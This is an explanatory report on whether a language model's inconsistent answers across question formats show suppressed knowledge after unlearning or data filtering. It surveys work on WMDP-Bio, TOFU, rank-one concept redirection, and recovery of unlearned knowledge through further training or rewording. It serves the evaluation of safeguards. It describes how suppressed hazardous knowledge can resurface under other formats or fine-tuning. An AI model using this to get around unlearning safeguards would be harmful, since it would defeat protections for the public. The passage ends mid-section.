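# Inconsistent answers across question formats as evidence of suppressed or absent knowledge in language models

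## What the question formats measure, and three ways of not answering

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and it writes by choosing one token at a time. It learns many facts in training, and testers usually find out which ones by asking it questions. The results depend a good deal on how they ask. A model may pick the right answer out of four but fail to write it without the options, or it may answer one wording of a question correctly and miss another.

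These inconsistencies matter most in models that are supposed to lack certain knowledge. Developers sometimes keep material on subjects such as biological weapons out of a model's training data, or try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. If such a model fails one question about a fact but answers another correctly, it may still contain that knowledge. But models never trained on the fact can show the same pattern, and so can ordinary models that learned it poorly.

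### One fact in five formats

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the harmless fact that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947 as an example. A tester could ask about it in at least these ways, with 1939, 1943 and 1951 as the wrong options.

| Format | What the model sees | What it must produce | Scoring | What guessing gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The question and four years, lettered A to D | One letter | Right if the likeliest letter is the one beside 1947 | 25% |
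| Cloze | The question, with no list of options | Nothing; the tester reads off a likelihood for each of the four years | Right if 1947 comes out likeliest | 25% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | "Stephen King was born in the year ___" | The missing year | The probability of 1947, or simply right or wrong | No fixed level |
| Free generation | "When was Stephen King born?" | An answer in its own words | A grader compares the answer with 1947 | Close to zero |
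| Rewording | "What is Stephen King's year of birth?" | An answer in its own words | As for free generation | Close to zero |

In multiple choice, the model never has to produce "1947". *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (Joshi, Saha and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities of the letter tokens and counts the most likely letter as the model's choice. Blind guessing is right 25% of the time, but a model that doesn't know the fact can do better by using what researchers call a shortcut, a clue in the options such as the answer's length.

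Cloze uses the same four candidates and never shows them side by side. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, run the model four times, once per candidate, and record how likely the model finds each one as the continuation of the question. Probabilities multiply from token to token, so a long answer starts at a disadvantage, and they correct for length. If length means the number of tokens *n*, the score of an answer *a* to a question *q* is

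$$\text{score}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

and the candidate with the highest score wins. For four-digit years the correction hardly matters. For answers that run to a whole sentence it matters a lot. Some questions don't survive the conversion: "all of the above" means nothing to a model that cannot see what is above.

Fill-in-the-blank questions have no wrong options to choose from, so there is no 25% chance score to compare with, and the tester has to get a baseline from a model that was never trained on the fact. Ye and Joshi both report probabilities for this format. Ye and colleagues score an answer by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, rather than counting right answers. Before any unlearning, the model Mistral-7B gave the correct answers an average probability of 64% when they asked plainly, and 27% when they asked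 for the same answers letter by letter. Some of that drop may occur only because spelling a word out adds more factors to the product. A score of this kind is therefore best compared with the same model's earlier score in the same format.

Free-generation answers are hard to grade, although the format looks like a fair test of what a model knows. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, sample eight responses to each question, have a second language model mark them, and calculate the share that is correct. Joshi and colleagues instead use ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. In one of their examples, about an invented author named Hina Ameen who won a medal in 2010, the model wrote out the full sentence about the medal but gave the year as 1995. Nearly every word matched the reference even though the year was wrong.

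Rewordings have all of these problems, and the new question may also no longer ask for the same fact. "What is Stephen King's year of birth?" clearly still does, but the reversed question, "Who was born in 1947?", has millions of correct answers. Calderon and colleagues use reversed questions, but they discard a fact if a search finds more than one acceptable answer to any of its questions.

These papers use the word "cloze" for different tasks. In *Deep Ignorance* it means ranking hidden options, as in the table. Joshi and colleagues use it for filling in the masked last entity of a sentence. The arithmetic is nearly identical. Joshi and colleagues take the *n*th root of the product of the token probabilities, and the logarithm of that number is the score in the formula above. But *Deep Ignorance* checks whether the correct option scores higher than three others, whereas Joshi and colleagues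 report the number itself. So "60% on cloze" would be a decent result in *Deep Ignorance* and an extraordinary one in Joshi and colleagues' paper. In this report, cloze always means ranking hidden options.

A format gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same facts in two formats, with each score measured relative to chance for that format. If chance is 25% in both formats, a model that scores 45% on multiple choice and 25% on cloze is 20 points above chance on multiple choice and at chance on cloze.

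### Unlearning and data filtering

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. The facts or texts to remove make up the forget set. Some methods train the model to refuse questions about the forget set and others lower the probability of its text, but all of them start from a model that has the knowledge. The alternative is to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Joshi and colleagues describe this as the gold standard but very expensive, since it requires the whole training set and the computing power to process it again.

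A model trained without the material is a useful reference even if nobody plans to deploy it. Its answers to the same questions show how a model responds to that test when it lacks the knowledge.

TOFU, a dataset that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, makes such a reference easy to obtain. It consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, twenty pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on the pairs (that is, train it a little further) and then try to make it unlearn some of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the original model cannot have been trained on facts about them. It is an imperfect reference because it has not been trained on TOFU's style of question either. A model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors would be a fairer comparison. Joshi and colleagues treat that model as the target of unlearning, but they test against the original.

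In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a topic before training, so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* describes this in unusual detail. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from biology papers close to the dangerous topics, producing a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They flagged any document containing two or more of these terms, which was about 8% of the main training text. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, used only for the last stretch of training, the team restored flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same total amount of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models provide a proper never-trained reference for biology, though an imperfect one. The blocklist caught about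 98% of the documents it should have in a labelled test set, so a filtered model has probably still trained on some of the dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions, to test what the models had learned. Subject experts wrote it as a harmless stand-in for biological-weapons knowledge, covering topics such as virology, reverse genetics and the history of bioterrorism. The set tests facts, and a high score does not mean that a model could help anyone build a weapon. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) lists WMDP-Bio as its measure of hazardous-knowledge "recall", although a model only has to recognize the answer to a multiple-choice question. O'Brien and colleagues distrusted the full set and made two smaller ones from it, one of 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options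 alone and one of 1,076 questions that work as cloze.

### What an outsider wants to know

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories include some basic form of data filtering in their safety work. Outsiders have had little evidence for checking developers' claims about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published by 2025 and found several mentions of filtering, but no precise account of what the developers removed, how much of it they removed, or how they knew that the filtering had worked. Even an honest developer may have filtered badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties of filtering.

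The stakes are highest for models whose weights anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for filtering because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. If a developer has only suppressed the knowledge, anyone with the weights may be able to recover it by training the model further. The risk is similar but milder for a model behind a company's interface, where a user may draw out the knowledge with a wording that the developer did not try.

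Someone with access to the weights can investigate this directly. Ye and colleagues assume a harder case, in which an outsider can send ordinary questions in any format but cannot see inside the model. If the interface returns only text, without token probabilities, the outsider cannot run cloze tests in the sense used here. They can still use multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank questions marked right or wrong, free generation and rewordings.

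### Absent, weak and suppressed knowledge

When a model fails to answer a question, the knowledge it needs may be absent, weak or suppressed. Knowledge is absent if the model never acquired it or no longer stores it in any form. It is weak if nobody suppressed it but the model learned it so poorly that it shows it only when the question helps. It is suppressed if the model still stores it but no longer shows it in response to some or all questions.

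These definitions depend on both a model's current weights and its history. Knowledge is absent if the weights don't hold it now, but whether it is weak or suppressed depends on whether someone altered the model to suppress it. Two models could answer every question the same way, yet a fact would count as suppressed in one because of an unlearning run and weak in the other because it appeared only once in the training data. Someone who sees only the answers couldn't tell these cases apart.

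Calderon and colleagues offer a test for part of this, built from answers alone. They take a fact from Wikipedia and give the model the passage leading up to it, typically about a hundred words, then ask it to finish the sentence or to answer a question about it. If the model is right more than half the time on either task, they count the fact as encoded. To count as known, the fact must pass the same bar on all four of a set of plain questions: two wordings in the original direction and two reversed. In symbols, where *g(q)* is the share of correct responses to question *q*,

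$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

with *E* standing for the two passage tasks and *Q* for the four plain questions about the fact *f*. A fact that is encoded but not known, even when the model may reason before answering, they call a recall failure. In an ordinary model that is roughly weak knowledge, and in a model that has gone through unlearning it could be suppressed knowledge. Nothing in the test separates the two. Nor does failing the passage tasks prove absence, since a thorough enough unlearning method might block those as well.

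A cue shorter than a whole passage can also correct errors. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Depending on the model, this corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens. The first token also narrows the possible answers, so Sok and colleagues do not conclude that the model already knew the fact in every corrected case. If a model splits 1947 into "194" and "7", for example, the cue leaves only ten years to choose from.

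### Two hard cases

If a model shows no sign of knowing a fact in any question format until it is trained further, whether the fact was suppressed or newly learned depends on what that training contained. O'Brien and colleagues took models that had been through circuit-breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen text, and trained them further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological threats. The models' scores on the biology questions recovered quickly, while the scores of the filtered models did not move after the same training. Since WikiText taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, it can hardly have taught the circuit-broken models, so their knowledge must have survived the circuit-breaking. By the definition above, this is suppression, and it would still be suppression if the models had failed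 every question beforehand and shown no format gap.

Training on the forbidden material itself is harder to interpret. The same team trained models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and any recovery could be suppressed knowledge returning or new learning. Only the speed of recovery can help distinguish the two, and only when compared with how fast a reference model never trained on the material learns from the same text. The filtered models resisted this training much better than the circuit-broken ones. An outsider who can only ask the model questions can't run either experiment.

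Knowledge that no question can elicit still counts as knowledge in a model with open weights, because a determined user would try to recover it through further training. It is more reasonable to say the model lacks the knowledge if it stays behind an interface and nobody trains it again.

The other hard case is a fact that the model ranks first among the options but never writes. A mild version involves only weak knowledge of the fact, with nothing suppressed. Suppose a model gives 1948 a probability of 0.40 as King's year of birth, 1947 a probability of 0.05, and each of the three wrong options on the test 0.01. The cloze format marks the model correct because 1947 is more probable than the other three options. But when asked to write its most likely answer, the model writes 1948, which was not among the options.

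In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions, such as who made a vehicle or who married whom, and sampled a thousand answers to each. On 56% of the questions, all thousand were wrong. They then added the true answer to the list and scored every candidate with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is correct. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one, though it was in none of the model's thousand answers. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, the model mostly answered BMW, which makes an engine of that name, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

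Nobody had made these ordinary models forget anything, so if the probe is right, this is also weak knowledge, in an extreme form. But a random ranking would also sometimes put the true answer first, especially where the thousand samples contain only a handful of different answers. More important for an outsider, the ranking came from inside the model. When Gekhman and colleagues ranked the same candidates by output probability, as cloze does, adding the true answer never helped, so such a fact looks absent when tested through questions alone.

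### When a gap counts as evidence

Suppose an outsider finds a format gap in a model whose developer claims to have filtered the data. How far should that move anyone towards thinking that the knowledge is there and suppressed? Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{suppressed} \mid \text{gap})}{P(\text{not suppressed} \mid \text{gap})} = \frac{P(\text{suppressed})}{P(\text{not suppressed})} \times \frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{suppressed})}{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{not suppressed})}$$

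where "not suppressed" covers both absent and weak knowledge. Everything hangs on the last fraction. With invented numbers: if 90% of suppressed models show a gap of a certain size and 5% of the others do, finding one multiplies the odds by 18. If 75% of the others show it, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2, and the outsider has learned almost nothing. It makes no difference to this how striking the gap looks.

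Models that never learned the facts also show large gaps between question formats. Joshi and colleagues tested the original Llama-2 7B, which had not been trained on any text about TOFU's authors, with four-option questions about ten of them. It got 59% right. On the masked-sentence version, it gave the right words an average probability of about 0.003. Someone told that this model had successfully unlearned the authors might well have mistaken the gap for a remnant of knowledge that it never had. Fine-tuning on the facts raised the multiple-choice score only to 65%. The masked-sentence probability rose to about 0.018, which is still tiny for a model just trained on the answers, so that score is hard to interpret without a reference score.

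Weak knowledge also produces gaps between question formats, even in the best models. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33%. The definitions inflate this gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two passage tasks, but as known only if it passes all four plain questions. Still, developers had little reason to suppress facts from Wikipedia, and the models recalled many of them under only some kinds of question.

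## Why unlearning can stop at the format it was trained on

Absent and weak knowledge both produce format gaps, so a gap can point to suppression only if unlearning produces gaps too. There is some reason to expect this, because unlearning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which developers compute on texts in one format. Whether the forgetting spreads to other formats depends on what the training happens to change inside the model.

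Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, *D_f* the forget set, and *D_r* a retain set of material the model should keep. The forget loss ℓ_f decreases as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss ℓ_r decreases as it gets better on the retain set, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, from which one can infer which formats the forgetting should reach.

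### What each loss should reach

Refusal training uses questions from the forget set and makes a refusal the likely reply:

$$\ell_{\text{refusal}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f,\; y \in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, *x* is a question, *y* is a refusal such as "I don't know" from a list *D_IDK*, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* after *x*. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, which becomes less likely only because the refusal takes some of its probability. The effect should therefore be large on plain questions, smaller on sentences with a gap, and very small on multiple choice, where the model hasn't been trained to refuse. If the tester only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, even a model that gives refusals a high probability could get full marks, because a refusal can take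 probability from all four letters without changing their order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one to prefer and one to avoid. For unlearning, the preferred reply is a refusal and the one to avoid is the model's original answer. This trains the model directly against the correct answer, but still only when that answer follows a question.

Gradient ascent needs no questions. Ordinary training makes each next token of a text more likely, and gradient ascent does the reverse by minimizing

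$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

for each forget text, where *x_t* is the token in position *t* and *T* is the number of tokens. If the text is prose about Stephen King, "1947" becomes less likely after words about his birth. Plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions both need that token, so both should suffer. The letter "A" beside 1947 in a multiple-choice question isn't in the prose, and nothing pushes it down directly.

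A logarithm has no lower limit, so gradient ascent never finishes and can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes this by keeping only the "reply to avoid" half of DPO:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y* is the text to forget, *x* is whatever comes before it, π_ref is the model before unlearning, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and β is a positive constant. If *r* is the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one, the loss for one text simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β), and its gradient with respect to log π_θ is 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). At the start *r* is 1, so the gradient is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) sets β to 0.3.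 With that value, the gradient falls to 0.67 when the text has a tenth of its old probability, and to 0.22 at a thousandth. NPO's gradient therefore shrinks as the text becomes less likely, while gradient ascent's stays at 1, but NPO trains on the same tokens and should affect the same formats.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities out of its forget loss altogether:

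$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

One unlearning method trains the model on the forget texts to reduce the squared distance between the list of numbers that a middle layer computes and a random list of the same length, multiplied by a positive scaling factor. The later layers then have noise to work with whether the model has to produce a word or a letter, so this method should depend least on format. It should be weakest against prompts that differ so much from the forget texts that they never trigger the noise. The circuit-breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tested works on a similar principle.

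Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio using Llama-3 8B Instruct. As expected, refusal-based methods lowered multiple-choice accuracy much less than the others did. But NPO lowered it as far as RMU did, although nothing in NPO's loss singles out option letters. They attribute NPO's effect to a collapse in the model's output scores, which also hurt its writing on unrelated tasks. We can therefore use a method's loss to predict the format where forgetting should start, but sufficiently harsh training can spread the damage well beyond that format.

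### Two patterns in the fall

Ye and colleagues measured how much unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answer in each format. They took 200 famous people, whom the models had learned about in ordinary training, and trained a model to forget one person at a time. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on prose about the person, while refusal training and DPO trained on question-and-answer pairs. The reported figures are averages over the first 100 people. Each fall is relative to the probability before unlearning, so a drop from 50% to 40% counts as 20%.

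On Llama-3 8B, refusal training cut the answer's probability by 58.12% on plain questions, 34.03% on fill-in-the-blank and only 5.67% on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues call this cross-task transfer failure, meaning that the model seems to have forgotten less the further the test format is from the training format. Gradient ascent cut the probability by 42.47% on plain questions and 48.95% on fill-in-the-blank, but only 20.03% on multiple choice. They call this unseen token generalization failure, because training had directly lowered the probability of the answer's words but not of the option letters.

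To test this more carefully, they built a benchmark called ORT, with some 12,000 questions about the people to be forgotten and nearly 23,000 about things the model should keep. It adds a fourth format, in which answers are spelled out letter by letter. The fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions cover one set of facts, and the plain and spelled-out questions cover another. The headline drop from 58% to about 5% compares results across these two sets. The matched comparison for refusal training still shows a large difference, 34% against 5.67%.

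Asking a model to spell out its answer is the most direct test of the token explanation, because only the output tokens change. On Llama-3, gradient ascent cut the probability of plain answers by 42.47% and of spelled-out answers by 14.62%, as the explanation predicts. On Mistral-7B, the probability fell more for spelled-out answers (54.78%) than for plain ones (42.50%). But the probability of spelling out answers about *retained* facts also fell by 41.51%, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling.

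Refusal training also made the model less likely to give correct answers about things it was supposed to keep. On Llama-3, the probability of those answers fell by 48.11% on plain questions and 29.11% on fill-in-the-blank, nearly as much as for the forgotten people. The model had largely learned to refuse questions. Results on general benchmarks fit this reading. Models trained with refusals or DPO kept their scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, but got clearly worse on TriviaQA, where they had to write the answer.

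### How far can a letter's probability fall?

The same relative fall in the probability of the correct answer can mean different things in different formats. On a plain question, a model that lacks the fact gives "1947" a probability near zero, so unlearning can lower the probability by nearly 100%. On a four-option question, such a model still gives the correct letter a probability of about 25%. A 20% fall from 31% would therefore reach about 25%, and the forgetting would be complete. The same fall from 80% would reach only 64%, and the model would retain much of the knowledge.

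In Ye and colleagues' tables, the average probability starts at 71.48% for Llama-3 and 68.19% for Mistral. Assuming four options per question, chance is 25%, so reaching it takes a relative fall of 65% for Llama-3 and 63% for Mistral. The table below rescales their results. Its last two columns show how far each method moved the probability from its starting value toward 25%, as a share of the full distance, first for the facts to forget and then for the facts to keep.

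| Model | Method | Fall on fill-in-the-blank | Fall on multiple choice | Share of distance to 25%, forget set | Share of distance to 25%, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Gradient ascent | 49% | 20% | 31% | 14% |
| Llama-3 8B | NPO | 53% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Llama-3 8B | Refusal training | 34% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama-3 8B | DPO | 27% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient ascent | 41% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
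| Mistral-7B | NPO | 55% | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 24% | 11% | 18% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 38% | 11% | 17% | 20% |

The main conclusion still holds. No method came close to 25%, and even if the questions had only two options, gradient ascent on Llama-3 would have covered only two thirds of the distance to 50%. Fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice results also still differ in every row, although for gradient ascent on Llama-3 the gap narrows from 49% versus 20% to 49% versus 31%.

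The two families of methods do not divide as neatly on Mistral, where refusal training and DPO lowered the right letter's probability more than gradient ascent and NPO did. They lowered it at least as much for retained facts, so the drop reflects general damage and is little evidence of forgetting. DPO on Mistral even produced a slightly larger fall on fill-in-the-blank questions than on the plain questions used in training. The evidence that forgetting fades with distance from the training format therefore comes from Llama-3.

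A bigger problem is that the study has no reference model that never trained on text about these people, and one would be hard to find because they are so famous. The 25% floor assumes that the options contain no clues to the answer, but they may contain many, as Llama-2's 59% on TOFU's unfamiliar authors showed. If a model with no knowledge of these people would average 57% on these questions, then gradient ascent, which left Llama-3 at 57.16%, completed the unlearning. Refusal training left it at 67.43%, which would still be too high. So the claim that refusal training barely affected multiple-choice answers is better supported than the claim that gradient ascent stopped partway.

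Averages also don't show how the forgetting is spread across the facts. A starting value of about 71% could mean that the model is certain of 62% of the answers and guesses the rest. Gradient ascent could then have produced the same average by erasing about three in ten of the known facts and leaving the others untouched, or by weakening all of them a little. And because the score is the letter's raw probability, a model that starts a refusal instead of giving the letter could score below 25% without having forgotten anything.

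### Is it the letters or the questions?

Some further evidence supports the idea that letters escape the suppression. When the prompt lists the options, a tester can compare the probabilities of the four letters or of the four answers written out in full. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models further to see whether their knowledge would return. Accuracy returned to the original model's level when they scored by letter, but did not recover as much when they scored by answer text. This difference would be expected if the unlearning had suppressed the words more than the letters.

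The obvious remedy is to include the letters in the unlearning. Paul and colleagues in effect tried this with claims from scientific papers. For each claim, they had GPT-5 write up to eight questions: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank with two options, and questions that give an assertion and a reason and ask whether each is true and whether the reason explains the assertion. They divided the questions into two sets, unlearned one set and tested both. The unlearning therefore made letters and the words "True" and "False" less likely, as well as phrases.

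It helped very little. On claims from computer science, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) lowered the OLMo model's score from 94% to 58% on the questions used in training, but only from 89% to 88% on other questions about the same claims. The answers in both sets were letters and true/false judgements, so unfamiliar answer tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The forgetting seems specific to the questions used in training.

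Learning to avoid one answer letter would not fully explain the model's errors after unlearning either. Paul and colleagues tested ten four-option questions in all 24 orders of the options. The original model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 114, a drop of 113. Each question's right answer keeps its original letter in only six of the 24 orders, so avoiding that letter could cause at most 60 new errors. The unlearning therefore seems to have removed some knowledge of the content, or at least made it harder to use, though ten questions are a small sample.

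The exception to the main result was Llama-3 8B with NPO plus training on retained material. On claims from retracted papers, its score fell from 85% to 33% on the unlearned questions and from 76% to 13% on the other set. Broken answers or a trained tendency to avoid the right ones would explain this better than missing knowledge, even though the second drop looks like transfer. These questions mostly offer two or four answers, so a model that lacked the knowledge should still get at least about 25% by guessing. The same model also dropped from 65% to 51% on MMLU.

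### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues propose editing how the model represents the person's name, to avoid depending on any question format. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), relies on earlier findings that a model collects information about a subject in its early layers, at the last token of the name, and that later layers use that information to retrieve facts. If the model represents "Stephen King" as Donald Trump at that point, every later step should go wrong in the same way, whatever the format.

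The edit works on one weight matrix *W* in a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Ye and colleagues first run five sentences containing the old name through the model and average the inputs that *W* receives at the end of the name. Call this average **k**_f and the matrix's normal output for it **v**_f. They also record the layer's average state for the old name, **h**_f, and for the replacement, **h**_t. The output they now want is

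$$\mathbf{v}_r = \mathbf{v}_f + (\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_f)$$

which is the old output plus whatever separates Trump from King at that layer. They then look for a change Δ to the matrix such that (*W* + Δ)**k**_f comes close to **v**_r. To protect everything else, they allow only changes that have no effect on inputs they collected from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. A formula gives Δ directly, so the edit needs no training on a forget set and takes 21 seconds, against up to 40 minutes for DPO.

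Redirection lowered the probability of the correct answer on Llama-3 by 71.47% on plain questions, 59.62% on fill-in-the-blank, 28.72% on spelled-out answers and 24.50% on multiple choice. On retained facts, the probability fell by at most 7.82% on either model, and none of the trained methods kept that fall as small. On multiple-choice questions, redirection covered 38% of the distance to the 25% floor on Llama-3 and 29% on Mistral. Its lead over the other methods was wide, except over gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-3, where it was modest. But redirection never trained on any format and still shows a large gap between formats, so the training format cannot be the only cause of such gaps. The answer options may help the model, or the edit may fail on some prompts.

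The choice of replacement has some effect on how well the old facts stay hidden. Among four people, the more famous replacements hid them better. "Avocado" and "Minecraft" worked slightly less well than people generally did as replacements, and using random noise instead of another concept was also slightly less effective.

A redirected model also answers differently from one that never learned the facts. When Ye and colleagues asked for King's first novel, the edited model named *The Art of the Deal*, and it gave Queens, New York, as the place where his family settled when he was eleven. On multiple choice, such a model may well favor whichever option fits Trump, and its probability for the correct letter could fall below chance. The facts about King are presumably still in the later layers, and a question that identifies him without using his name might retrieve them. By the definitions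 used here, this knowledge is suppressed, even if the model consistently fails to give it.

### Forgetting measured against a model that never knew

Joshi and colleagues had compared formats earlier, in 2024, using the original models, which had never been trained on TOFU, as a reference. They trained Llama-2 7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on TOFU's author profiles in question-and-answer form, then made the models unlearn ten of the profiles in the same form, with tests every six training steps. Besides gradient ascent and gradient difference, they used KL minimization, which raises the loss on the forgotten profiles while keeping the model's predictions about the others close to what they were before unlearning.

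The table gives their results for the forgotten authors after 24 steps. The question-and-answer score is ROUGE (overlap in wording), and the fill-in-the-blank score is a length-adjusted probability.

| Model | State | Question and answer | Multiple choice | Fill-in-the-blank | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Never trained on the authors | 0.40 | 59% | 0.003 | 37% |
| Llama-2 7B | Trained on them | 0.93 | 65% | 0.018 | 41% |
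| Llama-2 7B | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 58% | 0.009 | 38% |
| Llama-2 7B | Gradient difference | 0.40 | 60% | 0.015 | 37% |
| Llama-2 7B | KL minimization | 0.76 | 63% | 0.015 | 43% |
| Phi-1.5 | Never trained on the authors | 0.43 | 68% | 0.057 | 35% |
| Phi-1.5 | Trained on them | 0.93 | 65% | 0.22 | 27% |
| Phi-1.5 | Gradient ascent | 0.45 | 66% | 0.12 | 28% |
| Phi-1.5 | Gradient difference | 0.39 | 60% | 0.11 | 30% |
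| Phi-1.5 | KL minimization | 0.43 | 67% | 0.11 | 31% |

Gradient difference on Llama-2 looks like perfect unlearning when tested with questions and answers, where its score almost exactly matches the never-trained model's. On fill-in-the-blank, its score has moved less than a fifth of the way from the trained model's to the never-trained model's. The gap between formats is smaller on Phi-1.5, where all three methods have essentially reached the never-trained model's score on questions and answers but have moved only 60% to 67% of the way on fill-in-the-blank.

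A likely explanation for these results is that unlearning disrupts the start of the model's answer. Once the model has written a wrong first phrase, the rest goes wrong too and its ROUGE score collapses. The fill-in-the-blank prompt supplies the correct beginning, so the model only has to get the last few words right. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 ends up repeating a single word when asked where the author Hina Ameen studied, yet correctly completes the fill-in-the-blank sentence with "the University of Cambridge". The results do not fit the idea that forgetting is weaker in formats far from the training, because the fill-in-the-blank prompt repeats the question and most of the answer sentence from training, which makes it very close to the text that the model unlearned.

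The match on questions and answers is also less impressive than it looks, because the model's score on the authors it was supposed to retain fell from 0.94 to 0.42 over the same 24 steps.

The multiple-choice results differ considerably from those in Ye and colleagues' study. Gradient difference lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 65% to 59.5%, a relative fall of only 8%, but this is nearly all the way to the never-trained model's 59%. The gap between 65% and 59% is only twelve of the 200 questions, however, so the test could measure little forgetting. It could not measure any in Phi-1.5, because training on the authors had not raised that model's accuracy, which was 68% before and 65% afterwards.

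The analogy format has a similar problem. The prompt lists authors paired with facts about them, and the model must choose the matching fact for another author from several options. Training on the authors raised Llama-2's score by less than four points and lowered Phi-1.5's by more than seven. The wrong options come from different categories, such as a prize when the correct answer is a writing style, so a model can sometimes choose correctly from the pattern alone. In Joshi and colleagues' sample prompt, the right answer even appears among the example pairs.

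## Choosing the right option without knowing the answer

The original Llama-2 got 59% of Joshi and colleagues' multiple-choice questions right, although the authors in them do not exist. A question about an equally imaginary town shows how a model can do this:

*Why did the town of Varnholt move its weekly market from Monday to Thursday in 1871?*

- A. The Moon had changed its orbit.
- B. The townspeople had abolished Mondays.
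- C. A new goods train reached the town every Wednesday evening, so traders could have fresh stock on their stalls the next morning.
- D. Thursdays are always warmer than Mondays.

The correct answer is C, and choosing it requires no knowledge of Varnholt. C is by far the longest option and the only one with any detail. The other three are absurd, so a model can eliminate them. General knowledge also points to C, since markets depend on deliveries. Even a model that saw only the four options could infer that the question was about moving something from Monday to Thursday, and choose C.

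Published tests contain subtler versions of these clues. On *PersianMedQA* (2025), a set of four-option medical questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Preview got 35.60% right from the options alone. It got 46.8% right in medical ethics because it could rule out options such as withholding information from a patient and favor ones that mentioned informed consent.

Length and detail may also explain some apparent recoveries of unlearned knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports an attack on an unlearned model that raised its accuracy on 21 of 28 questions from WMDP-Cyber, the computer-security counterpart of WMDP-Bio. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions but in only one of the other seven. Perhaps the attack partly restored the model's skill at guessing, but with so few questions the difference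 could easily be luck.

### WMDP-Bio without the questions

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They then gave three larger models the options without the questions. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) had already run this kind of test in *Artifacts or Abduction*, with four models on three datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did better than always giving the most common answer.

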